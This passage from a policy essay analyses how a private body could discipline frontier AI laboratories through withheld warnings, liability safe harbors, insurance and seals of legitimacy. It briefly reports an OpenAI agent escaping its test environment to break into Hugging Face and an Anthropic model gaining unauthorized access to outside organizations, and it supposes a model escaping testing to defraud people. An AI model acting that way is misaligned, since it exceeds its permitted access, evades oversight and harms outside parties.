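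The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have opened it or published a charter. In late September they were still considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom had not been formally approached. They had not decided who could join, and Stan reported that they had not set out the authority's enforcement powers either.

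What the authority could withhold depends on those unsettled points. If it runs its own tests, it can deny them to an offender. If it collects incident reports and passes on the lessons, it can stop sharing them with the offender. Its members' votes would also matter more than votes in the Forum, because the authority plans to set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation. A laboratory without a vote could find that its rivals had set a threshold just below its next model. Such fears partly explain why the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

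The authority could also use accreditation to discourage auditors from working for an expelled laboratory. If large customers came to trust only auditors it had accredited, it could withdraw accreditation from any that kept working for the laboratory. Medieval Iceland's ban on harboring outlaws put similar pressure on third parties. The reported plans do not include such a measure, and the laboratory could still hire an auditor that did not care about accreditation.

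At first, however, the authority could not use the threat of expulsion against some of the companies whose models concern it, because they would not be members. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organization, which may do little to solve the problem. A charter that named the penalties for breaking a rule and who could impose them would be some evidence against that suspicion.

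### Denying safety knowledge to a careless laboratory

If the members expel a laboratory for skipping its safety tests and stop sending it warnings, they cut off the developer that probably needs the warnings most. An attacker could then use a jailbreak that every member already knows about to get weapons advice from that laboratory's model, and the victims would be people who had nothing to do with the skipped tests. The members may suffer too, from the attack itself or from the public's reaction to it. They may therefore hesitate to withhold warnings, which makes the threat less credible.

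A rough calculation shows how withholding warnings can do more harm than the threat of it prevents. Suppose a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of skipping a test this year without the threat, and a 30 percent chance with it. If a skipped test adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster, the threat lowers the risk by 0.2 points. But if the members find and expel a fifth of offenders, as in the earlier example, the laboratory still has a 6 percent chance of being expelled. If each year without warnings adds 2 points to the risk at an expelled laboratory, the policy adds an average of 0.12 points for every year an expulsion lasts, so it does more harm than good if expulsions last longer than 20 months.

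These invented numbers illustrate a real conflict. The members could limit the harm by withholding warnings for only a few months, but they would lose much of the deterrent effect.

The best reply is that the body can keep sending urgent warnings to everyone while denying an offender its vote, its certificate and the use of the testing facilities. This fits the Forum's aim of raising safety knowledge across the industry, including among companies that are not members. In 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: what developers should tell the public, what they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves. A governance body could sort warnings in a similar way. It might use the Forum's new rating method to send warnings about severe jailbreaks to every developer and warnings about minor ones only to members, though the Forum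 has not proposed this use.

The body could also warn a laboratory that has been careless with tests by telling it which weakness to fix and how, while sharing the collection of working jailbreaks only with members in good standing. Such a collection is dangerous if it leaks, and the laboratory may not protect its files any more carefully than it ran its tests.

This safer kind of exclusion costs the offender less, however. If urgent warnings account for $60 million of a membership worth $100 million a year, an offender that still receives them has only $40 million a year to lose. The most the patient laboratory would spend on compliance then falls from $64 million to about $26 million a year. To make up the difference, the vote, certificate and facilities would have to be worth more, which depends mostly on whether customers, insurers or courts care about them.

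Another difficulty is that laboratories may disclose less in confidential reports if the organization collecting them can also punish its members. The Forum warned in its May 2026 brief that information loses its value quickly when companies fear that sharing it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. A laboratory that reported an accident caused by a skipped test would give the organization evidence against itself, so it might send a vaguer report or none. The organization could promise not to use shared reports in disciplinary cases, but it would then need another way to find out about the skipped test.

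Information about distillation may be the best kind to withhold. It is valuable to a laboratory, and losing it mainly hurts the laboratory's own profits. The public would still face some risk, since someone who copies a model may leave out its safeguards. But losing these reports would not immediately make a member's models an easier source of weapons advice, as missing a warning about a new jailbreak might.

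## Withholding protection from liability

Withholding protection from lawsuits makes a laboratory easier to sue. This is an advantage over withholding safety warnings, which may make the laboratory more dangerous. The usual form of protection is a safe harbor, a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated condition, such as holding a safety certificate. A private body can't create one by itself, because it has no power over the rights of people its members injure. A legislature has to pass the rule, but it can then let private certifiers decide which laboratories qualify. California considered doing this in 2025, but the law it passed in 2026 left the protection out.

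### What a certificate changes in court

Suppose a criminal uses a laboratory's model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $50 million. To win a negligence suit against the laboratory, the hospital must show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care, that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. It must also prove the size of the loss. Causation may be the hardest part, since it was the criminal who chose to attack.

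A law could give the laboratory's certificate any of four effects on this suit:

| Legal rule | Effect of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The jury may weigh it along with everything else. |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes that the laboratory took reasonable care until the hospital produces evidence that it did not. |
| Affirmative defense | The laboratory wins by proving that it had the certificate, even if it was careless. |
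| Full immunity | The hospital has no claim, and the judge can dismiss the suit at the start. |

A presumption of care gives a laboratory limited protection. The hospital suing it already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that gives way to contrary evidence mostly defeats suits that had little evidence behind them. The presumption also doesn't help against a claim of strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms however careful it was. An affirmative defense is much stronger. It differs from immunity mainly because the case lasts longer and the laboratory spends more on lawyers before winning.

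A laboratory that loses its certificate goes back to ordinary liability law. Under California's 2025 proposals, a laboratory would have been protected only if its model had a certificate when the injury happened. A laboratory that lost its certificate in June could therefore face suits over injuries in July, even from a model it had released years before. This would worry a laboratory with millions of users, and especially one that had published its model's weights and could not recall the copies. But the rule would still protect a laboratory that lost its certificate in June from suits over injuries in May, even if the certifier revoked the certificate because the laboratory had skipped a test in January.

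### What the protection is worth

The protection is worth the damages and legal costs the laboratory expects to avoid. Suppose it faces 20 suits a year like the hospital's, each for $50 million. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the form of protection matters.

| Legal rule | Chance of losing each suit | Legal costs per suit | Expected cost per year | Value of the certificate per year |
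|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% | $2 million | $140 million | – |
| Presumption of care | 8% | $2 million | $120 million | $20 million |
| Affirmative defense | 1% | $0.5 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0.1 million | $2 million | $138 million |

With the same chances of detection and expulsion as in the earlier example, the patient laboratory would spend up to $77 million a year on compliance to keep an affirmative defense, but only about $13 million to keep a presumption.

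These values shrink if courts would rarely hold the laboratory liable anyway. Suppose it would lose only one suit in a hundred without a certificate, and each rule reduced this chance by the same proportion as before. An affirmative defense would then be worth $39 million a year, of which $30 million is savings on legal fees. A presumption would be worth $2 million. Suits over misuse may well be this hard to win, because the plaintiff has to blame the laboratory for an injury that somebody else chose to inflict.

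A single disaster could matter more than all the ordinary suits, since a 1 percent chance each year of a $20 billion judgment would add $200 million to the laboratory's expected annual costs. Protection against that judgment would give the laboratory a strong reason to join, but it would also leave the largest number of victims without compensation. Even in the ordinary suits, $90 million of the $120 million that an affirmative defense saves would otherwise have gone to injured people. Unlike a shared warning, this benefit therefore comes at the expense of outsiders.

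### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a system built on this kind of protection. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's bill. Under his plan, a government commission licenses private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. If a developer chooses to join, the private body audits it once a year, and the certificate protects it from tort claims (civil suits over injury or loss) arising from other people's misuse of its models. The private body can revoke the protection if the developer stops complying.

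The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escapes from an internal test and starts defrauding people. In the hospital's case, the certificate would defeat a claim of ordinary carelessness, but probably not a claim that the laboratory had hidden a skipped test from its auditors. The exception for deceit partly closes the gap in the California rule, since the laboratory could lose its protection for injuries that happened before anyone discovered the deceit.

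Ball argues that misuse suits are a poor way to govern AI because a model is a platform, like electricity or the telephone. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Because intelligence has so many uses, he adds, it is hard to name a misuse a model's developer could not have foreseen. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, and plaintiffs would tend to sue the richest company involved, regardless of who was most to blame. He also points out that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

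But the comparison with telephones is a problem for the plan. If judges find it convincing, they will dismiss misuse suits even against laboratories that have no certificate, and the protection will be worth little. Ball's case for the plan is therefore strongest if he expects courts to get these cases wrong, and he seems to. In an earlier version of the proposal, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he had come to see tort liability as one of the most severe risks to AI innovation, though a year earlier he had not counted it among the major ones. He acknowledged that the plan depends on how much the protection is worth to developers.

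That earlier version offered protection from all tort liability, but only in the state that adopted it. California has about 12 percent of the American population. If suits were spread evenly and each state applied its own law, protection worth $120 million nationwide would be worth about $14 million in California. Ball would prefer a federal law, partly because it would set a single national standard.

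Ball also considers weaker forms of protection. A legislature could give full protection only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths, and offer either a presumption of care or no protection above it. This would leave laboratories liable for disasters, but it would remove the most valuable part of the protection. Another option is a presumption of care for every tort claim, though he thinks some companies would then decline to join.

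Because the plan is voluntary, he describes it as "all upside" for developers. A developer that dislikes its certifier can leave and return to ordinary law, so it can lose at most the protection and some of its reputation.

### Certifiers that compete by leniency

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that none can become slow or needlessly expensive. But a laboratory might pick the one with the weakest requirements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the state's bill, similarly warns that certifiers in need of clients have a reason to lower their standards.

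As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke the license of a negligent certifier, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. In the Hyperdimensional version, he imagines two developers that use a certifier with a reputation for laxity. One of them releases a model with a well-known weakness, which the certifier has quietly agreed to overlook, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. The certifier loses its license, and both developers lose their protection. The innocent developer can find a new certifier, but the one that released the flawed model may struggle to.

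This is fair to the innocent developer, but it weakens the safeguard. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a laboratory $40 million a year but has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its license, and the laboratory could get a new certificate within six months. If the protection is worth $120 million a year, the laboratory's expected loss is $6 million a year, compared with the $40 million it saves. It would prefer a strict certifier only if the lenient one's loss of its license would cost the laboratory more than $400 million, the value of over three years of protection.

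The commission could make clients of a failed certifier wait longer for new protection, but some of them would have done nothing wrong. It might also hesitate to act against a certifier that most of the industry used, since doing so would expose all those companies to suits at once. Ball concedes that the power is a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. Regular inspection of the certifiers, which his plan also includes, would probably be more effective, but the commission would have to be able to recognize a weak audit.

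### California's first version and its critics

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify AI models and applications. Certification gave an affirmative defense, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

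The shield was much wider than the one in Ball's paper. It covered more than misuse, and it protected both the developer of a certified product and the companies that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". Its analysis describes a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not sue the company or the developer. Ball's proposal would not have produced that result, since it excludes self-driving cars and does not protect a company from its own careless use of a model.

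Fathom and 21 individuals supported the March version. Academics and other AI experts among them argued that the technology changes too fast for traditional agencies to keep up. Fathom also hoped to become a certifier, and told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify. Consumer groups including Consumer Attorneys of California and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bill, as did business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet wanted the state to use existing standards organizations. Trade associations do not speak for every frontier laboratory, but their opposition suggests that the extensive protection the bill offered their members did not outweigh their objections.

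The committee's main objection was that immunity would make companies less careful. A company that may have to pay for the harm it causes has reason to keep looking for new dangers. Once it has immunity, it has little financial reason to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose, for example, that a $5 million precaution would prevent an average of $8 million in harm to other people. A laboratory that expects to pay for the harm will take the precaution, but one with immunity will take it only if the certifier insists, and the certifier may not know that the precaution exists.

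Ball replies that liability does not reliably produce the right precautions either. If a developer discovers an unlikely but severe danger that no outside researcher has noticed, negligence law gives it a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The committee made nearly the opposite argument about immunity, that a company liable only for intentional harm has a reason not to look for dangers at all. Any rule that depends on what a company knew gives it some reason not to know, so both arguments seem right, and compulsory tests would help under either system.

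Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the shield was also unnecessary. A company that follows good safety standards can already tell the court so, and if the standards are bad, its victims should not lose their case because the company followed them. Ball would answer that this leaves the outcome to an unpredictable jury. That concern is fair, but it supports modest protection better than nearly complete protection. A reader of Hyperdimensional suggested a compromise in which a good audit score would greatly reduce a company's liability without removing it.

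Every version of this approach has the same conflict. When the protection is worth more to a laboratory, the laboratory will work harder to keep its certificate, but it also has less to fear from harm that the certifier failed to anticipate.

### How SB 813 lost its protection

At the end of April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would overcome it. The Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 10 to 0. In May the Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, where the committee holds bills that may be expensive, and the bill went no further that year. The committee's staff had warned that the presumption might encourage new claims and complicate court proceedings.

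In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). But the version of January 5, 2026 offered no protection. It renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and kept their power to certify and decertify models, but a certificate no longer had any stated effect in court. The Senate's analysis of that version does not explain why the protection was dropped, and still repeats the earlier warning about what the presumption would cost the courts.

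The most likely reason for removing the protection is that it had lost the bill more support than it had won. Consumer groups had asked McNerney to remove it, and business groups had opposed the bill despite it. Several of the consumer groups were still listed as opponents in January but not by July, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. However, removing the protection left the plan without "clear incentives" for companies to take part, as TechNet pointed out in January.

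Legislators rewrote the bill several more times. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) proposed a clause on how courts should treat an audit. On August 30 the bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It became law on September 9 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation.

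The final text contains no immunity, affirmative defense or presumption. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. A company may pay the IVO that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result. A company that dislikes its assessment can still hire a more lenient IVO the next time, and no company has to hire one. The final text also omits the earlier provisions on certifying and decertifying models. The state can therefore exclude a bad IVO, but IVOs have no legal protection to withdraw from a bad laboratory.

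The remaining clause concerns audits. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If Consumer Attorneys of California were right about what courts could already consider, the clause adds little. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the final bill, feared that the clause would lead courts to expect voluntary audits. A laboratory without an audit might then have to explain to a jury why it had none, even though the law also says that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

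An audit can also hurt a laboratory in court, because if the report lists a weakness that the laboratory never fixed, an injured person's lawyer will want to show it to the jury. Careless laboratories may therefore prefer not to be audited, though careful ones may still welcome it. Anthropic supported the final bill and argued that independent evaluators were needed to check developers' work, so at least one frontier laboratory wanted IVOs without a liability shield.

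### Protection without a certifier

Other proposals offer legal protection that no certifier controls. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over their products' errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use those products to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and the specification that guides its behavior, and tell professionals about its known limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

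Under the RISE Act, a court would decide after an injury whether the developer had met these conditions. That might encourage developers to disclose more, but a governance body would have no protection to withhold. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is somewhat similar. A company has a defense against the state's attorney general if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks. A governance body could gain influence there if its framework were recognized, but it still could not revoke a company's defense.

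Legislators have also begun to require audits outright. A 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would license IVOs and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The federal licensing agency could refer problems to the attorney general. Laboratories could not opt out of these legal duties by giving up protection from liability, as they can under Ball's system.

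### Insurance that depends on a certificate

Insurers could charge certified laboratories lower premiums without changing anybody's right to sue. In the worked example, a laboratory with no legal protection expects to pay $140 million a year in damages and legal costs. If certified laboratories had a fifth fewer claims, an insurer could charge each of them about $28 million a year less, before accounting for its own expenses and profit. A laboratory that lost its certificate would lose the discount.

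An insurer also has a reason to be strict that a certifier lacks, because the insurer pays when a model with a worthless certificate causes harm. American nuclear power companies have linked their insurance to membership in an industry safety body. But insurance and legal protection partly work against each other. If a safe harbor defeats most suits, a laboratory needs little insurance and gains less from a discount on it.

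Insurers are only beginning to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits against it. This comes close to making cover depend on certification, but the company's main customers are businesses that sell or use agents, so it is weak evidence that insurers could discipline a frontier laboratory.

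Withholding protection would be a stronger threat if ordinary insurance became scarce. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about tort liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day care providers unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. If the same happened with AI and insurers would cover only certified laboratories, a small developer might have to get certified to stay in business, but a leading laboratory could pay its own claims. OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of about $50 billion a year by late November 2026, so the $140 million in the example is about one day's revenue.

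Insurers may therefore have more influence over a leading laboratory through its customers. A hospital is less able than the laboratory to pay for a disaster itself, so it would have a strong reason to buy from a certified laboratory if its insurer refused to cover harm from uncertified models.

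## Withholding legitimacy

A hospital choosing between certified and uncertified models has no good way to find out which laboratory tests carefully, because the testing records are private and few hospitals could judge them. Investors, job applicants and regulators have much the same problem, so they look for more visible signs, such as membership of a respected body, a signature on a public pledge, or a seal. A laboratory that loses one of these keeps its models and its legal rights but loses some legitimacy, meaning other people's willingness to believe that it is careful. A governance body can withdraw a seal without a statute, but how much the laboratory cares about losing it depends largely on who else holds it.

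### When a seal carries information

Economists call a visible act a "signal" if others can infer a hidden quality from it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that a degree can persuade employers that an applicant is able even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. Similarly, buyers can learn something from a seal if careless laboratories find it too hard to get. But they learn almost nothing from a pledge that nobody checks, because any laboratory can sign it.

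Suppose a hospital group would pay $10 million a year for a careful laboratory's model and $6 million for a careless one's, and assumes that any laboratory without the seal is careless. If only careful laboratories hold the seal, losing it costs a laboratory $4 million a year for each customer like this one. If a quarter of the holders are careless, the group will pay only $9 million for a model with the seal, so the loss drops to $3 million, and if three-quarters are careless, the loss drops to $1 million.

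The careful laboratories may leave well before that. Suppose one of them could convince the hospital without a seal by spending $1 million a year to publish its test results and invite in outside experts. It would keep $9 million. If one of six seal holders is careless, the seal brings in $9.3 million and the careful laboratory stays. If two are careless, the seal brings in $8.7 million and it leaves. Its departure makes the remaining holders worse on average, which gives the next careful laboratory more reason to leave, and eventually only careless ones want the seal. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes this process, called adverse selection, in the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

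Expelling a careless member therefore punishes the member and protects the seal. Customers also learn more from an expulsion than from a laboratory's decision not to join, since a laboratory may stay out because it dislikes the paperwork or distrusts the other members.

### The chemical industry's test

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 by making a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the early years they reported on their own progress, and the association required no outside audits.

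Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic emissions that American plants must file with the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of its size and industry. They found no sign that the program had made members of the association improve faster than other firms, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even though the program may not have caused it.

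A later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Companies chose whether to join, so studies of this kind can't rule out other differences between participating plants and the rest, but neither study found the improvement that the program's supporters would have predicted.

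The program seems to have worked very well against industrial accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, so managers already wanted to prevent one and the codes taught them how. Much of the harm from pollution, by contrast, falls on other people. If so, a voluntary AI program might do a good deal to reduce dangers that laboratories fear for themselves, such as the theft of a model, but do little to restrain them where the public bears the risk.

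Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade programs, in chemical distribution, forestry and textiles, in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). They found that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep a program from attracting the worse polluters. The forestry association had removed companies over its rules. Four programs are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from other differences between the industries, but the result fits the theory. Related evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Outside auditors inspect each plant and can withdraw its certificate. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American plants in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) and found that certified plants cut their emissions more than the rest. Regular outside checks may account for much of the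 benefit even if expulsions are rare.

The chemical association itself later began to require outside certification.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The first major pledge that AI companies made to a government was closer to Responsible Care in its early years. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do.

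Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

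| Company or group | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

OpenAI had published evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple for four, but anyone relying on the signature alone would have treated them as equals. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

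These scores measure disclosure, so a company may have done more than it published. Most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scores can also overstate what a company did. Many companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images because they had no models that produced either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a positive step even if the company was doing something else that undermined it.

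Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other signatories averaged 41 percent. Companies that already disclosed more may have been more likely to join, so the gap isn't clear evidence that membership improves conduct. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. King and Lenox could compare members with outsiders, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their study can't show whether signatories did better than other companies.

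The scores do show that a company could sign, publish evidence for very little of what it had promised, and remain a signatory. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments or to remove a signatory.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that companies can sign and follow to show that they are meeting those duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

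Signing simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether a signatory is following the code, and will trust it more. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's one by one, and may face more requests for information and for access to test its models. A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefit of signing for the rest, and any signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Act also directs the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

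Twenty-one companies had signed the code in full by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

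For a year Meta risked very little by refusing, because the Commission could not yet enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On August 24 its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the regulator, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

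So far the non-signatories do not seem to have fared worse. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, would not name the companies that received questions about security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said some developers had received none because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. That contact could be an advantage of signing, though she didn't link the two. More than 30 companies also had to answer questions about copyright. The Commission chose them for not publishing the required summary of their training data or for ignoring its informal inquiries, regardless of whether they had signed.

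In October Virkkunen disclosed that the companies facing questions included OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories of the code. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. As of early December, the Commission had not announced any action against Meta or xAI over the code. The code is voluntary, so the Commission could hardly punish them for refusing it, though they may have received more questions in private.

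The estimated financial benefit of signing is also modest. Suppose that a company the size of OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, would need 20 more lawyers and engineers to deal with the regulator if it did not sign, at $400,000 each a year, and that signing lowers its chance of the maximum fine, $1.5 billion, by one percentage point a year. Signing would then be worth $23 million a year ($8 million in staff costs and $15 million in expected fines), or about four hours of revenue. The threat of the fine itself is far more serious, but signatories and non-signatories both face it.

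Even the extra scrutiny depends on the AI Office having the staff to carry it out. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* criticism of the Commission over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The full name of the "morally binding" White House accord of September 29, 2026 is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Besides President Trump, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company agreed to four steps:

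- adopt internal controls over its models' capabilities and alignment, including controls to stop models from hacking into other systems
- have its own staff monitor whether those controls are working
- hire an independent outside auditor to assess them
- set up a committee of its board to review what the internal and outside auditors find

Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. "Morally binding" seems to mean that a company that breaks its word should expect to lose only respect, which makes the accord an unusually pure test of whether losing legitimacy works as a sanction.

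The accord originally had no dates, which made it hard to break, but the government has since made it more definite. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3, after a meeting with the task force, the White House published the first deadlines, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

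This improves on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues studied those commitments, and one of their main recommendations was to state precisely what would count as keeping a commitment. The new deadlines are precise enough that a journalist can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired its auditor. But the deadlines are still voluntary, and the auditors have no set date for finishing. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor in December.

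Meta signed the pledge even though it had refused the European code and in June was the last major American developer holding out against federal review of its models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. Pressure from the White House may have changed its mind. Meta may also have found the pledge's four general steps much easier to accept than the European code's three chapters of detailed measures, which are backed by a regulator. Either way, Meta can now answer critics of its refusal in Europe by pointing to the pledge.

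Laboratories can choose from a growing number of such pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Each new pledge gives a laboratory another way to look responsible, so any one governance body has less leverage over it.

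### Whether lost legitimacy has cost a laboratory anything

None of the three cases has produced a quantifiable loss. Apple's score of 13 percent brought no penalty under the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Joint Commitment, with no obvious harm to either.

Meta is the most useful case because it refused publicly. In October 2026, 15 months after Kaplan's announcement, it released Muse Wonder, a model it described as equal to ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's shares rose as much as 4.7 percent. The rise makes it unlikely that refusing cost Meta a lot, but it is poor evidence that refusing cost nothing, since investors had many other things to react to. If distrust of Meta had lowered its value by 0.1 percent, nobody could have detected that in an ordinary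 day's trading, although it would come to $1 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

OpenAI's troubles over Hugging Face, which include a class-action lawsuit and the questions from Brussels, are more tangible. But they resulted from what its agent did, and OpenAI would have faced them whatever agreements it had signed. A governance body cannot count them as its own sanction, because it has no power to start or stop them.

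No organization has publicly expelled a frontier laboratory for breaking a safety rule. Meta never joined the European code, and Apple remained a signatory to its pledge despite its poor score. These cases suggest that a company loses little by refusing a pledge, or by neglecting one when nobody is checking. They don't show what would happen if a body that customers trusted examined a laboratory, found that it had skipped a test and publicly withdrew its seal of approval.

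### Recruits, investors and lawmakers

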